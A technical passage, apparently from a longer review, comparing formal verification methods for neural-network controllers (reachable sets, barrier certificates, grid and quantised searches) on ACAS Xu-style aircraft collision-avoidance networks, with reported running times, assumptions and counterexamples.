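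Lin and colleagues allow for errors in the estimated state by bounding the network's action over all estimates possible at each point. In a test with a simulated rover and one obstacle, NNV 2.0, a tool that propagates sets, computed an unsafe region with 1.9 times the volume of theirs after half a second and 3.2 times after 2.5 seconds. Their method took 27 seconds on a graphics processor, while NNV took 15 minutes on 24 processor cores.

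The wrapping effect also explains the growing gap, since NNV enclosed its sets in a box at every step. A tool that tracked how the coordinates depend on each other might have done better. The grid is not exact either, because the program has to interpolate between points. A strict proof would also have to bound the interpolation error.

Sampling did worse than either method. For another controller of the rover, Lin and colleagues simulated 10,000 runs from every grid point with random estimation errors. The runs missed many unsafe states that the Hamilton-Jacobi calculation found, because a collision required a particular sequence of errors that random sampling rarely produces.

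### Barrier certificates

A third option is to prove safety with a single function, called a barrier certificate, without following the system through time. The function B must satisfy three conditions:

1. B(x) ≤ 0 for every starting state.
2. B(x) > 0 for every unsafe state.
3. If B(x) ≤ 0, then B(x⁺) ≤ 0 for every possible next state.

A trajectory then starts where B ≤ 0 and never leaves that region, so it never becomes unsafe. For the running example, B(x) = x² − 4 is enough. If x² ≤ 4, the next state satisfies (0.4x)² ≤ 0.64, so B is negative there.

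A certificate can prove a loop safe even when grid refinement would never terminate, as in the earlier example with an actuator limited to 0.3 and initial states within 1.5 of zero. B(x) = x² − 2.25 proves that loop safe because a state within 1.5 of zero never moves farther from zero. Conversely, any invariant set of cells found with a grid gives a certificate, with B = −1 on those cells and B = 1 elsewhere.

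Finding B is difficult. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* describes a method that trains a second neural network as the certificate, alternating between training and solver checks as in the neural abstractions described earlier. Once the solver proves that no violation remains, the certificate is valid regardless of how it was found. The same method can verify other properties by using different conditions, such as those for Lyapunov functions.

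If the search fails, the system may still be safe and have a certificate of a form that the search did not try. The final check must also handle the controller, the plant and the certificate together, which again limits the size of all three. Lin and colleagues add that some barrier methods for uncertain state estimates have no solution when the bound on the estimation error is too large.

### Choosing a method

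| | Finite abstraction | Reachable sets without a grid | Hamilton-Jacobi analysis | Barrier certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dimension | few coordinates | up to 12 in ARCH-COMP | about three or four | limited by the solver |
| Horizon | unlimited | usually tens of control steps | usually fixed in advance | unlimited |
| Starting set | can be the whole region | small, or cut into many pieces | can be the whole region | anywhere that B ≤ 0 |
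| Property | safety, reach-avoid, temporal logic | safety and reach-avoid up to a time limit | worst-case margin of safety | safety; other functions for other properties |
| Network | any that a tool can bound or run on each cell | small feedforward networks, easier if trained for robustness | any that a tool can bound at each grid point | small enough for the final check |

Reachable sets are the natural first choice for a learned controller with many coordinates and a well-known starting state, such as a drone taking off from a pad. A finite abstraction is better suited to a system with two or three coordinates that must stay safe indefinitely from any starting state. To combine the two, a tool can propagate a small starting set forward until it lies inside a region that a grid or a certificate has already shown to be invariant and safe. The proof then covers unlimited time, and the grid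 only has to cover the region where the system settles.

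## Three verification methods compared on aircraft collision avoidance

Researchers have tried grids, state quantisation and set propagation on the same family of networks, which advise aircraft how to avoid each other. The studies used different networks and assumptions, so their running times are not directly comparable. The methods differ most in how much of the problem a proof covers and in what a failed proof means.

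### The networks and the collisions they must prevent

ACAS X is a family of collision avoidance systems that look up their advice in large tables of scores. The version for large manned aircraft advises pilots to climb or descend, while ACAS Xu, for unmanned aircraft, advises turns. The tables need more memory than certified flight computers can easily provide, so researchers trained neural networks to reproduce the table of an early ACAS Xu prototype in about a thousandth of the space. These are research networks, and none of the results below applies to a system in service.

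The prototype has 45 networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of τ, the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network receives the distance to the intruder, the angle to it, its relative heading and the speeds of both aircraft. Once a second, the active network outputs one of five advisories: clear of conflict, a weak turn left or right at 1.5 degrees per second, or a strong turn left or right at 3 degrees per second. A near mid-air collision again means coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

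Parts of ACAS X were not public in 2019, so *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* describes two open-source stand-ins. HorizontalCAS gives the same five turn advisories. VerticalCAS gives nine climb and descent advisories, and its τ instead measures the time until the loss of horizontal separation.

### A grid searched forward

Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers*, divided the state of VerticalCAS into 3.65 million cells, using 230 ranges of relative altitude, 43 ranges of climb rate, 41 values of τ and 9 previous advisories. The solver Reluplex determined which of the nine advisories the network could give somewhere inside each cell, answering 32.8 million queries in 175 CPU-hours. The program then searched forward from every cell with τ = 40 seconds and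 "clear of conflict" as the previous advisory. It found no path to a cell within 100 feet of the intruder's altitude at τ = 0, so the modelled aircraft cannot collide at that moment.

The proof assumes that the intruder flies level and the pilot obeys at once. After most advisories, the pilot accelerates at between a quarter and a third of g until the aircraft reaches the advised climb rate. After "clear of conflict", the pilot may accelerate at up to an eighth of g in either direction. The proof fails if the upper limit rises to half of g.

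The proof also fails if the pilot may follow any advisory from the past three seconds. Suppose the intruder is slightly above and the network advises a descent, but the pilot is still climbing. Once the pilot's aircraft is above the intruder, the network advises a climb, but the pilot may only then begin the descent advised earlier. This cycle can repeat until the two aircraft collide. Julian and Kochenderfer added a rule that allows only one reversal, and the proof then succeeded.

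Their second study replaced Reluplex with ReluVal, which is much faster on small cells. In an earlier test by Julian and Kochenderfer, on a car climbing out of a valley, ReluVal took 73 seconds to process 341,523 cells, while Reluplex took almost 16 hours. Running the network at 100 random points in each cell took longer than ReluVal and missed one action. For VerticalCAS, the second study used a finer grid of 653,600 cells for each previous advisory, and ReluVal completed the 52.5 million queries in 5.5 CPU-hours.

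This time the search continued past τ = 0, because an intruder flying in the same direction at the same speed could stay alongside. The set of reachable cells stopped changing after another 29 seconds, so the guarantee covers unlimited time. The study then let the pilot's acceleration vary around a fixed value for each advisory. The guaranteed separation at τ = 0 fell from 390 feet with no variation to 101 feet when acceleration could vary by 5 ft/s² either way. At 6 ft/s², the model reached a separation of 12 feet and the proof failed, although the path to danger may be spurious.

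HorizontalCAS needed a much larger grid, even though the study fixed the speeds of the two aircraft at 200 and 185 ft/s. Checking every combination of 74.1 million cells, 40 networks and 5 advisories took 14.8 billion ReluVal queries and 227 CPU-hours. The networks received the intruder's position in Cartesian coordinates, because distance and angle would have given looser bounds on its next position.

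If the intruder flies straight and the controlled aircraft turns exactly as advised, the two are at least 1,046 feet apart at every whole second from τ = 0 onwards. They approach each other at no more than 385 ft/s, so they also stay at least 850 feet apart between those seconds.

The same method can determine how long the system may ignore an intruder, for example while it avoids another one. The proof still succeeds if the system first reacts to an intruder straight ahead when it is 11,600 feet away, with corresponding limits in other directions. The proof fails for a smaller region whose limit straight ahead is 10,000 feet.

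The HorizontalCAS proof tolerates very little uncertainty. A slight variation in the turn rates broke it, though it held for a variation of 0.2 degrees per second after the networks were retrained to give advisories more readily. Initial attempts with equal speeds failed because the intruder in the model could move closer than a real one could. Allowing position errors of 5 per cent of the distance made the solver about a hundred times slower, and the proof failed again. In many cells the network could then advise either a strong left or a strong right turn, so the model contained paths on which the network kept reversing its advice until the aircraft collided.

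If the grid were extended to variable speeds, with the two speeds divided into 11 and 12 ranges, it would have 132 times as many cells, almost 10 billion. At the same rate, the solver would need about 30,000 CPU-hours.

### Quantised states searched backward

In 2022, Bak and Tran analysed the original 45 networks over their full range of speeds. They rounded the state before passing it to the network, and they searched backward from the collisions instead of forward from every possible start. Only relative positions and headings affect the advice, so they could assume that at the moment of collision the intruder is at the origin and flying due east. The algorithm works as follows:

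1. Cover all collision states with partitions. With steps of 500 feet, 100 ft/s and 1.5 degrees, this takes 4 squares for position, 11 and 12 ranges for the two speeds, and 240 for heading. There are also five previous advisories and two vertical cases, one with both aircraft at the same altitude and one with the aircraft closing in altitude. The total is 4 × 11 × 12 × 240 × 5 × 2 = 1,267,200 partitions.
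2. For each partition, compute where the aircraft were one second earlier. The equations are linear while the turn rate is constant, so multiplying the set by one matrix gives the exact answer.
3. List the quantised states that overlap this earlier set. Run the network on each of them, once for every advisory that could have come before, and keep those for which it outputs the advisory assumed in step 2.
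4. If the aircraft in a kept state are more than 60,760 feet apart, and so outside the system's range, report a path from a valid start to a collision.
5. Otherwise, repeat from step 2 with the kept states. If the network gave the required advisory in all of them, leave the set whole. If not, cut it along the boundaries of the quantised states.

A partition is safe once no earlier states remain. The search avoids the main source of spurious paths in a grid because it tracks sets of exact states and never rounds them outward to whole cells. It also needs relatively little splitting, mainly of the positions, because the speeds stay constant and every advisory turns the aircraft by a whole number of 1.5-degree steps.

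The search usually found a collision within a minute, and the original networks, without rounding, also led to collisions from the same starting states. The opening section describes two of these cases. In one, the aircraft is too slow for its turn to help. It flies at 140 ft/s and the intruder at 1,113 ft/s, and they are 309 feet apart 56 seconds after the first turn command.

In another case, the intruder flies at only 390 ft/s and the encounter lasts 159 seconds. Shortly before the collision, the intruder passes directly behind the controlled aircraft, where the angle to the intruder jumps from −180 to 180 degrees. At that moment the advisory switches from a weak left turn to a strong right turn. Bak and Tran consider the jump in the input a likely cause of the collision.

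Many of the collisions involved a slow controlled aircraft and a fast intruder. Bak and Tran therefore limited the controlled aircraft to speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 ft/s and reduced the steps to 250 feet and 50 ft/s. The search then proved the quantised system safe for all 3.7 million partitions in about 32 minutes.

Like every proof for a quantised controller, this one does not cover the original networks. If the exact state leads to a strong left turn and the rounded state to a strong right turn, the headings differ by 6 degrees after a second, and the two flights may receive different advice from then on. Bak and Tran suggest that installing the quantiser in the aircraft could make certification easier, usually with a small loss of performance.

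Bak and Tran test counterexamples on the original networks by taking a starting state from the middle of the unsafe set and simulating the flight without rounding. If the flight ends in a collision, the original system is unsafe. If it does not, they halve one of the quantisation steps and search again. They prove that this process eventually yields either a safety proof for the quantised system or a collision in the original one.

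For speeds between 950 and 1,000 ft/s, refinement revealed a collision in the original system at 964 ft/s. The aircraft are 498.5 feet apart at τ = 0, just under the 500-foot limit.

The safety proof also doesn't cover motion between its checks, which are one second apart. Aircraft approaching each other at 2,400 ft/s cross the 1,000-foot collision zone in less than half a second.

The random simulations described in the opening section total 150 million runs for each of the two vertical cases. When the aircraft were at the same altitude, the simulations found no collisions in which the controlled aircraft flew faster than 452 ft/s or the intruder flew slower than 928 ft/s. The backward search found collisions with the controlled aircraft flying at 882 ft/s and, in another case, with the intruder flying at 390 ft/s. When the aircraft were closing in altitude, the simulations found far fewer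 collisions, because a random start must also have the right value of τ.

The number of collisions in these runs does not measure the risk in real traffic, which developers usually assess by simulating realistic encounters with and without the system and comparing the number of collisions. In an earlier assessment of this kind, the estimated probability of a near mid-air collision was about one in 10,000 per encounter, with errors in sensing and control included. A system can do well on this measure and still cause collisions that would not otherwise have happened, as in the second case from the opening section, where the network turns an aircraft back into the intruder's path.

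### Sets propagated forward

Other researchers had already analysed the same 45 networks by propagating sets of states forward, using symbolic intervals or star sets. According to Bak and Tran, these analyses covered only specific scenarios with small sets of starting states. One difficulty is that when a set overlaps regions with different advisories, the program has to follow each advisory separately, and the number of branches can multiply every second.

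Hybrid zonotopes can represent many branches in a single set because they add symbols that can only be −1 or 1 to the continuous symbols of an ordinary zonotope. With b such symbols, a set can describe up to 2^b separate pieces. *Reachability Analysis Using Hybrid Zonotopes and Functional Decomposition* (Siefert, Bird and colleagues, 2023) tested hybrid zonotopes on the VerticalCAS task from ARCH-COMP.

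In this task, the controlled aircraft starts 129 to 133 feet above the intruder, with τ = 25 seconds, and is descending at 19.5, 22.5, 25.5 or 28.5 ft/s. It must be more than 100 feet above or below the intruder at each of the next ten seconds. After most advisories the pilot may choose one of three accelerations, which gives up to 3¹⁰ = 59,049 sequences of choices. Some tools cannot check all of them efficiently, so the rules allow a simpler model in which the pilot always chooses the middle acceleration, or one in which the pilot always chooses the acceleration that brings the aircraft closer together.

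Siefert and colleagues kept all the choices. They showed that only four of the nine advisories can occur in the relevant range of altitudes and climb rates, so they could leave out the networks for the other five. Building a set that describes one step of the closed loop took 2.8 seconds, and finding a violation took another 0.8 seconds. By their account, NNV was the only tool in the 2022 and 2023 competitions that computed reachable sets for this task, and it used the simplifications. CORA and JuliaReach only searched for violations by simulation.

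By 2026, CORA could also prove some cases safe. It does not normally support plants with discrete time steps and several controllers, so its developers wrote an algorithm for this task. Sasaki and colleagues report the following results.

| Initial descent rate | Middle acceleration | Worst acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 19.5 ft/s | proved in 0.22 s | proved in 0.12 s |
| 22.5 ft/s | proved in 0.13 s | violated |
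| 25.5 ft/s | violated | violated |
| 28.5 ft/s | violated | violated |

A calculation explains the second row. Suppose the aircraft starts 129 feet above the intruder and the network advises a climb from the first second. With the middle acceleration of 9.4 ft/s², the gap narrows to 103 feet after two seconds and then widens. With the weakest acceleration, 8.05 ft/s², it narrows to 98 feet after three seconds, which violates the limit.

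A violation found under either simplification is real, because the pilot is free to make those choices, but a proof covers only the choices that the simplification allows. Even picking the worst acceleration each second may not cover every sequence of accelerations, because a different choice can lead to a different advisory later.

The violations do not contradict the grid proofs for VerticalCAS, which concern the altitude gap from τ = 0 onwards. The ARCH-COMP task ends at τ = 15, when the aircraft are still 15 seconds from losing horizontal separation. Coming within 100 feet of the intruder's altitude at that stage counts as a violation in the task but is not a near mid-air collision.

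### The methods side by side

| | Grid, forward search | Quantised states, backward search | Set propagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| System analysed | VerticalCAS and HorizontalCAS | 45 ACAS Xu prototype networks with a quantiser | the prototype networks in specific scenarios; VerticalCAS |
| Main assumptions | limits on the pilot's response; fixed speeds in HorizontalCAS | perfect sensors, exact turns, intruder flies straight, one check a second | in VerticalCAS, three possible accelerations or only one |
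| Coverage | all starts in the modelled range; unlimited time in the second study | all starts and speeds in the search for collisions; only fast aircraft in the main proof | small starting sets; ten seconds in VerticalCAS |
| Computation | VerticalCAS 5.5 to 175 CPU-hours, HorizontalCAS 227 | usually under a minute to find a collision; 32 minutes for the proof | under four seconds for VerticalCAS |
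| Verdict | safe under narrow assumptions | original networks unsafe; quantised system safe if the aircraft is fast | VerticalCAS safe or unsafe depending on the descent rate |
| Meaning of a failed proof | danger may be spurious | quantised system unsafe; a simulation tests the original | real violation if the sets are exact or a simulation confirms it; otherwise unknown |

Bak and Tran also tested their method at the fixed speeds used for HorizontalCAS. It proved the quantised prototype safe in 60.6 seconds, while the grid method took 227 CPU-hours. The 60.6 seconds are elapsed time on a server with 128 virtual processors, so the computation may have taken up to 2.2 CPU-hours. That is still about a hundred times less than the grid method took, even though the prototype's networks are larger. However, the grid proof applies to networks that receive the exact state, and it can allow for limited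 variation in how pilots respond.

The grid proofs still have a weakness, which is that they rely on strict limits on the pilot's behaviour. The later study by Sydney Katz, Julian and colleagues, described in the section on random disturbances, replaced these limits with probabilities and calculated an upper bound on the collision risk.

The backward search is a sensible first step for a controller with few commands and inputs, because it can find a real collision before anyone spends hundreds of CPU-hours on a grid. If it finds none, the engineer can either deploy the quantiser and rely on that proof, or build the grid to verify the original network.
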